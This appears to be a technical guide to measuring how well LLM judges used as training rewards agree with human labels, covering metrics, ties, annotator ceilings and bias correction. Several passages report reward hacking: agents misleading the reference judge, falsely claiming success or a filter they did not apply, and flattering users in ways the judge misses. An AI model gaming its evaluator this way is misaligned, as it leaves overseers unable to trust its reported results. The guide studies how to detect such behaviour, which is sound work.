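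The spread of rewards also depends on the form of the verdict. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained agents to answer medical and scientific questions, using a judge that gave each answer either a true/false verdict or a rating from 0 to 10 on each of a list of criteria. Ratings produced fewer ties between answers in all eight settings. With the stronger of two judges, ratings also led to better agents in seven of eight comparisons, even though they matched the reference labels less often than true/false verdicts did. Many of the differences between agents were small, such as 16.4% against 15.8% on one medical benchmark, so the result is suggestive at best.

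In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained judges of five sizes to compare short stories. At every size, judges that reasoned before answering matched the reference more often than judges that answered directly. But in seven of eight comparisons, the agent trained with the direct judge reached a higher peak rating from the reference, and in five of them the gap was too large to be explained by chance in the matches. They also trained agents with versions of a reasoning judge saved at different points in its training. A version with 79.2% accuracy produced a better agent than a later one with 82.3%.

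The reference in that study was also a direct judge from the same model family, trained on Reddit votes, so it may favor the same kinds of stories as the other direct judges. When a different model compared some of the resulting stories, those from direct judges won 42 of 80 comparisons, which is no clear advantage. In one setting, 94% of the stories from an agent at its peak began with the same line, and most readers would probably not call that good creative writing, even if it was rated highly.

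*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* found that training on reasoning judges produced better agents than training on direct judges, at least according to its reference model. Before agent training, a direct judge with 14 billion parameters and a reasoning judge with 4 billion agreed with the reference about equally well (Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement, was 0.88 and 0.86). Agents trained on the direct judge then earned high rewards but poor scores from the reference, while those trained on the reasoning judge did well on both.

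But when the researchers read the outputs of one of these high-scoring agents, they found that it had learned to mislead the reference model instead of doing the tasks. The same outputs also fooled GPT-4.1 on a public benchmark. Fresh items labeled by the reference model would not have exposed this.

Given these results, a change in agreement is only limited evidence about the agent. If agreement on fresh items falls from 88% to 80%, the judge is giving more wrong rewards, but the agent may still be improving. If agreement stays at 88%, the rewards may be too close together for the agent to learn much from them, or the errors on the other 12% of items may all favor the same bad habit. Developers therefore also need to evaluate the agent directly.

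### Why agreement can fall when the judge is no worse

A pairwise judge usually compares two outputs of the current agent. Early in training, one may be good and the other clearly bad. Later, both may be good, which makes it harder for both people and the judge to pick the better one.

Wen and colleagues simulated human raters by dividing the gap in quality between two outputs by 0.5, then applying the usual formula for turning scores into preferences. A rater prefers the better output 88% of the time when the gap is 1, and 62% of the time when it is 0.25. If a judge errs as often as the rater and their errors are independent, both are right or both are wrong 79% of the time for the larger gap and 53% for the smaller one. Their agreement falls even though the judge's ability is the same in both cases. Even a judge that always picked the better output would fall from 88% to 62% agreement,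 because the labels are less reliable when the gap is smaller.

Outputs can also become harder to tell apart without becoming better. For example, if an agent starts every story with the same line, the judge has fewer differences to compare.

For a pass/fail judge, agreement can change simply because the agent succeeds more often. The agreement rate is

agreement = success rate × sensitivity + (1 − success rate) × specificity

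A strict judge might pass 80% of successes and fail 95% of failures. If the agent's success rate rises from 20% to 60%, agreement falls from 92% to 86%, even though the judge still recognizes successes and failures at the same rates. For a lenient judge that passes 95% of successes and fails 80% of failures, agreement would rise from 83% to 89%.

Two extra measurements help rule out these explanations. Developers can report agreement separately for successes and failures, so that a change in the success rate can't hide a change in the judge's errors or be mistaken for one. They can also have two people label each fresh item, which shows whether people have started to disagree with each other more. If judge–human agreement falls while people agree with each other as much as before, that is better evidence that the judge has a problem with the new outputs.

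### Scoring old and new items with old and new judges

When both the judge and the agent have changed, developers can separate the two effects by having the old judge and the new judge each score the old and the new items. Suppose they labeled 300 attempts by the starting agent before training. At iteration 50, people label 300 attempts by the current agent at the same kinds of tasks. The developers have retrained the judge in the meantime but kept a copy of the original. The agreement rates might be:

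| | Old items | New items |
|---|---|---|
| Old judge | 88% | 80% |
| New judge | 86% | 85% |

Comparing only the old judge on old items with the new judge on new items gives a fall of three points. The standard error is about 2.8 points, so the fall could easily be due to chance. The other two figures show larger changes in opposite directions. The old judge does eight points worse on the new outputs, and retraining has recovered five of those points.

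Retraining raised the judge's agreement with the human labels on the new items but may have lowered it by two points on the old ones. The effect on new items matters more for the next iteration because the agent will keep producing outputs like them. The effect on old items shows what the judge may have forgotten.

The comparisons also differ in precision, which is greater when both judges score the same items. If the new judge corrects 30 of the old judge's errors and makes 15 new ones, the gain of five points has a standard error of 2.2. On the old items, it might correct 12 errors and make 18 new ones, a loss of two points with a standard error of 1.8, which could be chance. The eight-point fall between old and new items compares two different sets of attempts, and its standard error is 3.0. (All of these figures treat the attempts as independent.)

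The eight-point fall still has several possible causes, and separate counts for successes and failures help to narrow them down. For the old judge, they might be:

| | Old items | New items |
|---|---|---|
| Successes that the judge passed | 74 of 90 | 130 of 150 |
| Failures that the judge failed | 190 of 210 | 110 of 150 |

The agent now succeeds 50% of the time, up from 30%. If the judge had kept its old error rates, this change alone would have lowered agreement from 88% to about 86%. The rest of the drop comes from the judge passing more of the agent's failures, 27% now compared with 10% before. It recognizes successes slightly better than it did.

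The new errors are all failed attempts that the judge passed, which suggests that the agent has learned what the judge will pass. If the attempts had merely become harder to judge, the judge would probably also have rejected more successful ones. The failures may also just be closer to success than before, so someone should read the 40 that the judge passed. If they share a trick, such as falsely claiming to have applied a filter, that would point to reward hacking.

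Comparing old and new items also assumes that the raters have kept the same standard. To check this, developers can mix a few dozen old items into the new batch, without telling the raters, and compare the new labels on those items with the original ones. They should also draw both sets from the same pool of tasks. Otherwise, harder tasks at iteration 50 could look like a change in the agent.

With a frozen judge, only the top row of the table applies, and any real difference comes from the items or their labels. A retrained judge requires extra scoring runs, but these are cheap. All 1,200 verdicts would cost about $16 at the 1.3 cents per call that Yang and colleagues paid for their web judge. The 300 new labels, however, would take about 235 hours at the pace of Sun and colleagues' annotators. Developers could therefore score the fixed items after every iteration but label fresh ones less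 often, perhaps every tenth iteration and whenever the reward rises unusually fast.

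## Choosing an agreement metric

A judge can agree with people on 92% of attempts and still miss most of the agent's failures, if failures are rare. Other metrics try to account for this in such different ways that one can be below 0.2 and another above 0.9 on the same verdicts. Which metric is useful depends on the form of the labels and how training uses the judge's output.

### Metrics for pass/fail labels

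Suppose a human and a judge each label n attempts as successes or failures. The agreement rate is

p = (attempts both call successes + attempts both call failures) / n

Some of these matches would occur even if both had labeled at random. Chance-corrected metrics estimate the rate of such matches, e, and rescale p so that perfect agreement is 1 and chance-level agreement is 0:

chance-corrected agreement = (p − e) / (1 − e)

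Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1 both use this formula with different values of e. Let h be the share of attempts that the human calls successes, j the judge's share, and q the average of the two. Then

for kappa, e = h × j + (1 − h) × (1 − j)

for AC1, e = 2q(1 − q)

Kappa's e is how often the labels would match if each rater assigned their usual share of successes at random. When nearly every attempt gets the same label, kappa's e approaches 1, while AC1's e, which never exceeds 0.5, approaches 0. *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013), which Gwet co-wrote, justifies AC1's e on the grounds that raters guess only when they are unsure how to classify an item. Most agreement on easy items is therefore real, even if those items all get the same label.

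Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

With one human and one judge, the observed disagreement is 1 − p. Alpha's expected disagreement is the probability that two labels drawn at random from all 2n labels differ, which is almost exactly 2q(1 − q). AC1 uses nearly the same number as its chance agreement. Alpha also works with several raters, missing labels, and numerical scores. For numerical scores, it measures disagreement as the squared difference between two scores.

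### The same 92% at two success rates

Suppose a human and a judge label 100 trajectories, and each marks 95 as successes. They share only one of their five failures:

| | Judge: success | Judge: failure |
|---|---|---|
| Human: success | 91 | 4 |
| Human: failure | 4 | 1 |

Observed agreement is 92%. For kappa, the chance agreement e is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, so kappa is 0.015 / 0.095, or 0.16. For AC1, e is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095, so AC1 is 0.825 / 0.905, or 0.91.

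Now suppose the agent succeeds only half the time. The human and the judge each mark 50 successes, again with four mismatches in each direction:

| | 95 successes in 100 | 50 successes in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 92% | 92% |
| Kappa | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| Alpha | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| AC1 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Real failures that the judge passed | 4 of 5 | 4 of 50 |

The low kappa in the first column correctly indicates a problem, since this judge lets most failures through. AC1 is high despite that problem. A judge that passed all 100 attempts would have an even higher AC1, 0.95, and a kappa of 0.

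However, kappa can also fall when the judge is as good as before. Suppose a judge always recognizes 92% of successes and 92% of failures, while the agent improves:

| Agent's success rate | Agreement rate | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92% | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 80% | 92% | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 95% | 92% | 0.50 | 0.91 |

Kappa may therefore fall on fresh items simply because training raises the share of real successes. This cannot happen on fixed items, where that share stays the same.

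Verbal labels for these numbers add to the confusion. On a common scale for kappa, 0.16 is "slight" agreement and anything above 0.80 is "almost perfect". Landis and Koch, who proposed the scale, acknowledged that its boundaries were arbitrary, according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*. A guide for radiologists, *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, advises against using the scale for AC1.

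### Kappa, AC1, alpha and error rates

The main argument for kappa is that a judge can't get a high value by giving every attempt the more common verdict. The argument for AC1 is that kappa can be very low even when raters rarely disagree. Wongpakaran and colleagues had pairs of clinicians diagnose personality disorders. One pair saw ten patients and agreed that nine did not have dependent personality disorder, but only one of the two clinicians diagnosed it in the tenth. Their agreement was 90%, but kappa was 0 and AC1 was 0.89.

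In small samples, a single disagreement can also change kappa a lot. Another pair of raters, who saw 19 patients, disagreed once about histrionic disorder and twice about antisocial disorder. Kappa fell from 0.64 for histrionic disorder to 0.44 for antisocial disorder, while AC1 fell only from 0.94 to 0.87.

Still, a kappa of 0 makes some sense for the first pair. They never agreed that anyone had the disorder, so their labels are no evidence that they can recognize it. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, have a larger example. Two annotators checked 200 pairs of answers for equivalence, with 92% agreement and an AC1 of 0.918. The researchers left out kappa because it collapses when one label dominates. But both annotators had called 183 of the pairs equivalent, and on the other 17 they agreed only once. (They also report a prevalence-adjusted kappa of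 0.84. For two labels it equals 2p − 1, so it is just the agreement rate on another scale.)

*Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (Mohtadi and Demartini, 2026) uses AC1 to compare language models with people at deciding which documents answer a search query. People had marked only 15% to 27% of the documents as relevant. In groups of similar documents whose labels barely varied, kappa fell toward zero, while AC1 still distinguished better groups from worse ones. AC1 was a good choice here, but the paper also cites evidence that language models call too many documents relevant, and no single coefficient can show which way a judge errs.

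Alpha has the same weakness as kappa. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges gave the same verdict on a reply after it was translated into other languages. When judging whether the reply was a refusal, two of the judges gave the same verdict across languages 99.89% of the time but had an alpha of 0.00. With 300 replies in six languages each, a single "yes" among 1,800 verdicts would produce these figures. The paper reports raw agreement alongside alpha and counts a judge as consistent only when both are high.

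For training, it is more informative to report the judge's two error rates next to whichever coefficient developers choose:

false-positive rate = real failures that the judge passed / all real failures

false-negative rate = real successes that the judge failed / all real successes

The false positive rate is 1 minus the specificity, and the false negative rate is 1 minus the sensitivity. In the example with five failures, they are 80% and 4%. Unlike kappa, these rates don't change just because the agent succeeds more often. Reporting them separately also helps because the two errors affect training differently. A false positive rewards a failure, which the agent may learn to repeat. A false negative discourages a success, but the agent may find other ways to succeed that the judge accepts.

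The drawback is that the false-positive rate is calculated only from the failures. A measured rate of four out of five is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 38% to 96%. Developers whose agent rarely fails therefore need to add failures to the gold set.

### Metrics for scores and rankings

If the judge gives scores, exact matches are too strict a test, because a 7 where the human gave an 8 is a smaller error than a 2. Mean absolute error is the average size of the gap:

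mean absolute error = average of |judge's score − human's score|

Averaging the differences between the judge's and the human's scores without taking absolute values gives the average bias, which shows whether the judge is too generous or too harsh. Both the average bias and the mean absolute difference require the judge and the human to use the same scale.

Rank correlations only require them to put the outputs in a similar order. Spearman's correlation is the ordinary correlation calculated on ranks. If d is the difference between an output's two ranks and there are no ties, it is

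Spearman's ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

Kendall's correlation counts pairs of outputs:

Kendall's τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Suppose a person ranks five answers A, B, C, D, E, and the judge's order is B, A, C, D, E. Two ranks are off by one, so ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. Nine of the ten pairs are in the same order, so τ is 0.8. Without ties, the share of pairs in the same order is always (1 + τ) / 2, so Kendall's correlation is pairwise accuracy on a different scale. A judge that uses a short scale will produce many ties. A version called tau-b corrects for them by replacing the number of all pairs in the denominator with √(pairs the human did not tie × pairs the judge did not tie).

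Developers should calculate rank correlations separately for each task and then average them. A judge that gives 8 to every answer on an easy task and 3 to every answer on a hard one may have scores that correlate well with human scores over the whole set. But it gives all attempts at the same task the same reward, so an agent that learns by comparing those attempts learns nothing from it.

| Metric | Labels it suits |
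|---|---|
| Agreement rate, kappa, AC1 | Pass/fail verdicts and other categories |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Categories or scores, especially with several raters or missing labels |
| Spearman's ρ, Kendall's τ | Scores or rankings of which only the order matters |
| Mean absolute error | Scores on a scale that human and judge share |

Kappa and AC1 also have weighted versions for ordered ratings, which count large disagreements more than small ones. The weighted version of AC1 is called AC2.

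### How to count ties

Pairwise judges and human raters may be allowed to call two outputs equally good, and the rule for counting these ties can change the reported agreement more than a better judge would. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) compared GPT-4 with human experts on 1,343 votes about replies to an opening question. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 66% of the time. On the 859 votes in which neither side had called a tie, agreement was 85%. Two other rules are possible, and the published counts are enough to work out roughly what they would give:

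| Rule | Agreement |
|---|---|
| A tie matches only another tie | 66% |
| A tie on one side only gets half credit | 78% |
| Drop every comparison with a tie | 85% |
| A tie matches anything | 90% |

The baselines differ too. Random verdicts would match about 33% of the time with three options and 50% with two.

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, ran into this difference when they found almost no agreement between crowd workers and GPT-4, with a kappa of 0.11. The MT-Bench study had reported about 80% agreement between language models and crowd workers. Wu and Aji point out that this figure leaves out ties and inconsistent verdicts, and that with them it drops to about 60%. (They do give ties half credit, but only when computing ratings of the competing models, not when measuring agreement.)

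Dropping ties can make an indecisive judge look as good as a decisive one. On votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing chatbots, GPT-4 agreed with people 87% of the time and Claude 84% with ties excluded. But those rates cover 1,944 of GPT-4's comparisons and only 1,475 of Claude's, out of about 3,060 each. With ties included, the rates were 64% and 53%.

Counting a tie as agreement with any verdict has the opposite problem, since a judge that always called a tie would score 100%. In *Single- vs. Dual-Prompt Dialogue Generation with LLMs for Job Interviews* (2025), this rule raised the agreement between two language-model judges from 30.5% to 86.5% in one comparison. The researchers treat ties as uncertainty and conclude that the judges agree well. The lower figure seems closer to the truth, because the judges usually gave different verdicts.

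A judge that almost never calls a tie can reverse more human preferences. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 called ties in only 4.25% of comparisons. It picked the same winner as people 2,298 times, compared with 1,862 for a method that scores answers against lists of key facts, but it also picked the answer people had rejected more often (1,102 times against 817). Excluding ties, the two methods agreed with people about equally often (68% and 70%). For training, wrong picks matter more than missed ties, because a reversed preference teaches the agent the wrong thing, while a tie gives it nothing to learn from.

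Whether a tie is an error also depends on the pair. Zhao, Wang and Chen tested judges on pairs of answers with the same content, where a tie was correct, and on pairs with a real but moderate difference in quality. As the prompts told judges more strictly to ignore citations, the judges stopped preferring answers just for having them. But some of the prompts also made the judges call ties on pairs with a real difference, although they still picked the right answer at least 93% of the time when the other was plainly wrong. If developers changed a judge's prompt in this way during training and dropped ties from the agreement rate, they could miss that the judge had become worse at detecting moderate differences, or even see agreement rise.

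The safest rule is to count ties the way training does and to report their share at every iteration. If the training software discards tied pairs, the relevant figures are agreement on the remaining pairs and the number of pairs left. Verdicts that flip when the answers swap places should also be counted the way training treats them. The MT-Bench study counted these as ties, but a loop that queries the judge only once per pair will train on them, so the gold-set figure should include them as ordinary verdicts.

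### Matching the metric to the reward

Pairwise accuracy is the natural metric for an agent trained on preferences, but it also depends on how close in quality the responses in each pair are. In the MT-Bench data, GPT-4's agreement with people rose from 70% for pairs of evenly matched models to nearly 100% for the most unequal pairs.

When the agent learns from the judge's scores, the size of the judge's errors matters as well as the order of its scores. Suppose people would give three attempts at a task 2, 6 and 7 points, and the judge gives them 6, 7 and 8. The order is the same, so both rank correlations are 1, but the mean absolute error is 2. If training counts any score of 6 or more as a success, the first attempt passes even though people would give it only 2 points.

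If the software instead compares each attempt with the others in its group, as in *OpenWebRL*, part of this error cancels out. A judge that scored every attempt two points too high would produce the same advantages as an accurate one. But the judge in this example also changes the spacing between scores. The human scores give advantages of −1.39, +0.46 and +0.93, while the judge's give −1.22, 0 and +1.22. The agent would learn nothing from the middle attempt, which people consider nearly as good as the best one. To detect such errors, developers need human scores for several attempts at the same task, so they can compare the two sets of advantages.

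Some methods reinforce only the highest-scored outputs, so errors further down the ranking hardly matter. If people rank five answers A, B, C, D, E, a judge that ranks them B, A, C, D, E will lead training to reinforce the wrong answer, while one that ranks them A, B, C, E, D will lead it to reinforce the right one. Both judges have the same rank correlations with the human ranking. A better metric here is how often the judge's top choice is also the human's, or how highly people rate the outputs the judge chooses. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy on pairs of very good and middling answers best predicted the results of reinforcement learning, which suggests that the top of the ranking deserves attention in other loops too.

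For a pass/fail judge, the equivalent is the share of passed attempts that really succeeded. In the example with 100 trajectories, this is 91 of 95, or 96%, but it is that high because the agent rarely fails. If the agent's success rate fell to 50% and the judge's error rates stayed the same, about 45% of the passed attempts would be failures, and an agent that trains only on passed attempts would train on them. This risk can be seen in advance from the judge's false-positive rate, which is 80%.

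A training loop may use the same verdicts in more than one way, so it can make sense to report several agreement metrics. Yuan and colleagues reported five for their self-rewarding model.

### Why high agreement does not validate the judge's scores

Developers often want to know whether the agent has improved, and the quickest way to check is to compare the judge's average scores for two versions. Arawjo (2026) shows in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* that a high agreement rate or kappa does not justify this comparison. The paper introduces evalstats, a software package for analyzing AI evaluations, and tests it in simulations.

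In many of these simulations, the groups of outputs were equally good but the judge was biased. A standard significance test should find a difference in about 5% of such cases, but on raw judge scores it found one far more often. For ratings on a five-point scale, the risk of finding a false difference was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, whether measured by a weighted kappa or a similar coefficient, and returned to 5% only when agreement was above 0.99. For pass/fail verdicts, the risk fell as kappa rose, but it could still be about 37% at a kappa of 0.81. Arawjo built the biases into the simulated judges, so these figures show what can go wrong but not how often it does in practice.

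Agreement measures how many errors the judge makes, but a comparison of two agent versions depends on whether those errors favor one version. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time both before and after training. Before training, the judge passes 90% of the agent's successes and 10% of its failures. Afterward, the agent writes more confident reports, and the judge passes 94% of successes and 14% of failures. Agreement is 90% and kappa is 0.80 both times, but the judge's pass rate has risen from 50% to 54%. With 2,000 attempts per version, a test on the judge's verdicts would give a p-value of about 0.01, and more attempts would make the false improvement look more certain.

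This also suggests why the risk can peak at high agreement. Very noisy scores can hide a small bias, but with a steadier judge the same bias is easy to detect and mistake for a real difference.

In Arawjo's example with real data, six language models scored 860 essays on four topics by students learning English. Their average scores agreed reasonably well with human raters on a sample of 30 essays per topic (weighted kappa of 0.66). The models' scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), but the human scores for all 860 essays did not (p = 0.47). The models were too generous to essays on one topic, by 0.15 points on a five-point scale, and slightly too harsh on essays about another.

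A biased judge can also hide a real improvement. In a second example, with simulated scores, new instructions made an AI assistant's feedback better but shorter. The judge favored long texts, so its scores showed no change, although its agreement with human labels was 0.83.

The remedy, prediction-powered inference, is the kind of correction that Ameur and colleagues simulated, which uses a random sample of human labels to remove the judge's bias. For an average such as the success rate, the calculation is

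corrected average = H + λ × (J_all − J_labeled)

H is the average human label in the sample, J_labeled is the judge's average score on the same outputs, and J_all is its average on all outputs. The software sets the weight λ between 0, which ignores the judge, and 1, which uses its scores fully, according to how well the judge predicts the human labels. If people label 200 of the later agent's 2,000 attempts, H will be around 50% and both of the judge's averages will be around 54%, so the corrected success rate will be about 50%.

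The correction also widens the margin of error to reflect the limited number of human labels, which simply subtracting the bias would not do. The judge's verdicts still make the estimate more precise than the human labels alone. With n labels among N outputs and a correlation of ρ between judge and human, the result is about as precise as

n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N))

human labels. In the example ρ² is 0.64, so the 200 labels are worth about 470. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4, where the judge adds about half again to the value of the labels, and considers a judge below 0.2 not worth using.

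In the essay example, the corrected test found no significant difference (p = 0.31). When Arawjo redrew the labeled sample 300 times, the full corrected analysis reported a false difference in 3.7% of cases. Testing the human labels alone avoided false differences equally well, so the judge adds precision, equivalent in this case to having 47 labels per topic instead of 30.

This correction is for claims about how good the agent is. The agreement rate does not need it, since the rate already compares the judge with human labels. The correction requires labels on a random sample of each version's own outputs. Arawjo advises at least 30 labels per version and gives no results for fewer than 15.

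If the judge matches all 30 labels, the correction treats it as flawless, even though a judge that is wrong 10% of the time would match all 30 in about 4% of samples. Arawjo suggests adding two invented items per version to the labeled sample, one that the judge scores slightly too high and one slightly too low. These leave the estimated bias at zero but prevent the correction from treating the judge as flawless.

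## The ceiling set by disagreement among annotators

The metrics in the previous section treat the human label as correct. But two people who label the same attempt often disagree, and a judge can't match both, so even a perfect judge would fall short of 100% agreement. Developers need to estimate this ceiling before they can tell whether 85% agreement is a good result.

### From human agreement to a ceiling

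Suppose every attempt is really a success or a failure, and each annotator labels it correctly with probability q, the label reliability. (This is a different q from the one in the formula for AC1.) Suppose also that annotators make their mistakes independently and mislabel successes as often as failures. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement between two annotators = q² + (1 − q)²

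A perfect judge matches one annotator's label whenever the annotator is right, so its agreement rate is q. If the gold label is the majority vote of three annotators, the judge matches it when at least two of them are right:

perfect judge's agreement with a majority of three = q³ + 3q²(1 − q) = 3q² − 2q³

| Label reliability (q) | Two annotators agree | Perfect judge matches one label | Perfect judge matches a majority of three | Perfect judge matches a majority of five |
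|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 62.5% | 75% | 84% | 90% |
| 0.85 | 74.5% | 85% | 94% | 97% |
| 0.95 | 90.5% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |

Human-human agreement is lower than the ceiling because it suffers from two people's mistakes, while a perfect judge's agreement suffers from only one person's. An ordinary judge can exceed it too. If the judge is right on a share a of the attempts, then

agreement with one label = aq + (1 − a)(1 − q) = 1 − q + (2q − 1)a

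When the judge's accuracy a equals the annotators' accuracy q, the judge agrees with an annotator as often as two annotators agree with each other. A judge that is right more often than the annotators therefore agrees with them more than they agree with each other. With q at 0.85, a judge that is right 90% of the time agrees with an annotator 78% of the time, compared with 74.5% for two annotators.

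Developers can also work backward from A, the measured agreement between two annotators:

q = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

For the phone tasks that Wang and colleagues labeled, the agreement rate between annotators, A, was 88.4%, which gives a ceiling of about 94% against a single label. The researchers who compared summaries for Stiennon and colleagues agreed 73% of the time, which gives a ceiling of 84%. A summary judge that matched a single label 75% of the time would agree with the researchers slightly more often than they agreed with each other, but would still be below the 84% ceiling.

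### How noisy labels hide a drop

If the judge's accuracy falls by δ, its agreement with single labels of reliability q falls by only (2q − 1)δ. A ten-point fall in accuracy therefore lowers agreement by seven points when reliability is 0.85, and by five when it is 0.75. The majority vote of three annotators with a reliability of 0.85 is as reliable as a single label at 0.94, so the same fall in accuracy would lower agreement by nearly nine points. Smaller drops in agreement also take more labels to detect, as the next section explains.

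Developers who know q can convert agreement back into accuracy:

accuracy = (agreement + q − 1) / (2q − 1)

With q at 0.85, a fall in agreement from 78% to 74% means accuracy has fallen from 90% to about 84%. The conversion magnifies random error by the same factor as the drop, so it doesn't strengthen the evidence that accuracy fell.

On fresh items, the same four-point fall could come from less reliable labels. If the judge stayed at 90% accuracy but label reliability fell from 0.85 to 0.80, the judge's agreement with the labels would also fall from 78% to 74%. If each item had two labels, developers would notice the change because agreement between the annotators would fall from 74.5% to 68%.

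Label errors distort the judge's error rates more than its agreement rate. Suppose the agent succeeds on 90% of attempts, and the judge passes 95% of the successes and 10% of the failures. With a label reliability of 0.85, annotators would mark 22% of attempts as failures, but well over half of these would really be successes. The judge would rightly pass most of them, so its measured false-positive rate would be 62% instead of 10%. If the agent succeeded only half the time, the measured rate would be 23%. A rising false-positive rate on fresh items may therefore just mean that the agent has improved.

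*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a correction that also works when annotators mislabel successes and failures at different rates. Let θ be the agent's success rate, s and f the shares of successes and failures that the judge passes, and s_H and f_H the shares that the annotators label as successes. Then

share passed by the judge and labeled a success = s_H × sθ + f_H × f(1 − θ)

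share passed by the judge and labeled a failure = (1 − s_H) × sθ + (1 − f_H) × f(1 − θ)

Developers can measure the left-hand sides and solve for sθ and f(1 − θ) if they know the annotators' error rates and if the annotators and the judge make their mistakes independently.

For scores, the equivalent of q is the reliability R, the share of the variance in human scores that reflects a common judgment and not individual error. The observed correlation is

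observed correlation = true correlation × √R

and the ceiling is √R. If two raters' scores correlate at 0.5, the reliability of one rater is 0.5, and a perfect judge would correlate with that rater at 0.71. Averaging k raters raises the reliability from R₁ to

R_k = kR₁ / (1 + (k − 1)R₁)

which is 0.75 for three such raters, with a ceiling of 0.87. Against their average, a fall in the true correlation from 0.80 to 0.70 appears as a fall from 0.69 to 0.61.

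### Hard items, shared mistakes and matters of taste

Some items are much harder to label than others. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) collected five human ratings for each of about 30,000 chatbot turns. All five annotators agreed on about a quarter of the turns. A judge that answered yes or no matched the winning label on 93% of those turns, on 80% of the turns where three or four annotators agreed, and on 75.5% where only two did. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) compares a judge with 320 human labels and also reports that the judge did worst on the category where the two annotators agreed least.

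When some items are harder than others, the estimated ceiling is too high. Suppose annotators are always right on half of the items and right 70% of the time on the other half. A perfect judge would match a single annotator's label 85% of the time, which is the real ceiling. But two annotators would agree 79% of the time, so the formula would estimate a ceiling of 88%. Majority votes also help less than expected, because the mistakes are concentrated on the hard items. A perfect judge would match a majority of three on 89% of items, compared with 94% if all items were equally difficult.

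A drop in the judge's accuracy is also harder to see if it occurs mainly on hard items, which seems likely. If accuracy fell by 20 points on the hard half, overall accuracy would fall by 10 points, but agreement with the human labels would fall by only 4.

A more direct way to estimate label reliability is to have someone carefully check a sample of labels. For *TamilEOT* (2026), a dataset for detecting when a caller has finished speaking, a listener checked the labels on 197 clips. The labels were right on 99.3% of the clips where the two label sources agreed and on 93.5% of those where they disagreed. Weighting these rates by how common each kind of clip was gave a ceiling of 97.1%. The best model scored 86.1%, so label errors could explain only a small part of the gap. Three of the listener's verdicts were wrong, so such a ceiling is itself an estimate.

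Mistakes that people and the judge share are more dangerous, because they raise agreement. Suppose an agent falsely claims success in 10% of its attempts and fools every annotator, while on the rest the annotators are right 85% of the time. A perfect judge would match a single annotator's label on only 76.5% of all attempts. A worse judge, which fell for the same claims and was right on 90% of the other attempts, would match 80%. If retraining taught the worse judge to spot the false claims, its agreement rate would fall. Adding annotators wouldn't help, since they would all be fooled.

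The usual independence assumption is even less safe when both raters are language models. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a pilot study in astronomy, people and models sorted the same 90 items into categories. Two leading models from different companies chose the same label for 67 of them, for a kappa of 0.60, but agreement between humans was only 0.17. Developers who used a second model to estimate label reliability would have greatly overestimated it.

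On some questions, people disagree because there is no single right answer. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) reviews research that treats such disagreement as information. If 60% of people prefer story A and 40% prefer story B, a judge that has to pick one can match at most 60% of individual preferences, however many people developers ask. The ceiling for a whole set is the share of people who hold the most common view on each item, averaged across all items.

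Estimates of the majority's share are too high when there are few annotators. If opinion is evenly split between two answers, the true share is 50%, but at least two of any three annotators will agree, and the largest group makes up 75% of them on average. With five annotators, the average is still 69%. When people disagree on a question, developers can ask the judge for a probability and compare it with the distribution of human answers. If 60% of people prefer story A, a judge that gives it a 60% chance is right and one that gives it 99% is too confident, even though both pick the majority's favorite.

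### What recent studies measured

Several recent studies report how well people agree with each other as well as how well they agree with a judge. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots for habits such as flattering users or presenting themselves as human. *Beyond Social Pressure* (Au and Noronha, 2026) tested whether chatbots give up their positions when users challenge them with philosophical arguments. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four annotators rated the same images as the judge. In *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025), 54 language models and three human experts compared answers with a reference answer.

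| Study | Items | Measure | Two people | Judge and one person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, first check | 90 | Agreement rate | 88.9% | 86.7% |
| Huang and colleagues, second check | 180 | Agreement rate | 86.7% | 82.2% |
| Au and Noronha | 152, of which 30 had two human labels | Agreement rate | 70.0% | 77.6% |
| *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* | 168 | Weighted kappa | 0.53 on average | 0.53 to 0.58 |
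| Han and colleagues | 1,994 | Kappa | 0.80 on average | 0.81 for the best judges |

Most of these judges do about as well as a typical annotator, and some do slightly better. But averages can hide large differences between kinds of item. In Huang and colleagues' second check, two people agreed on 75% of the replies checked for artificially casual, humanlike speech, while the judge agreed with a person 82.5% of the time. For flattery, two people agreed on 90% of replies, but the judge agreed with a person on only 70%.

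By the formulas above, the judge's accuracy would be about 96% for humanlike speech and 72% for flattery. These are rough estimates, because each human-human figure covers only 20 replies. Still, they suggest the low score for flattery comes from the judge and not from unclear labels. An agent trained on this judge might well learn to flatter in ways the judge misses.

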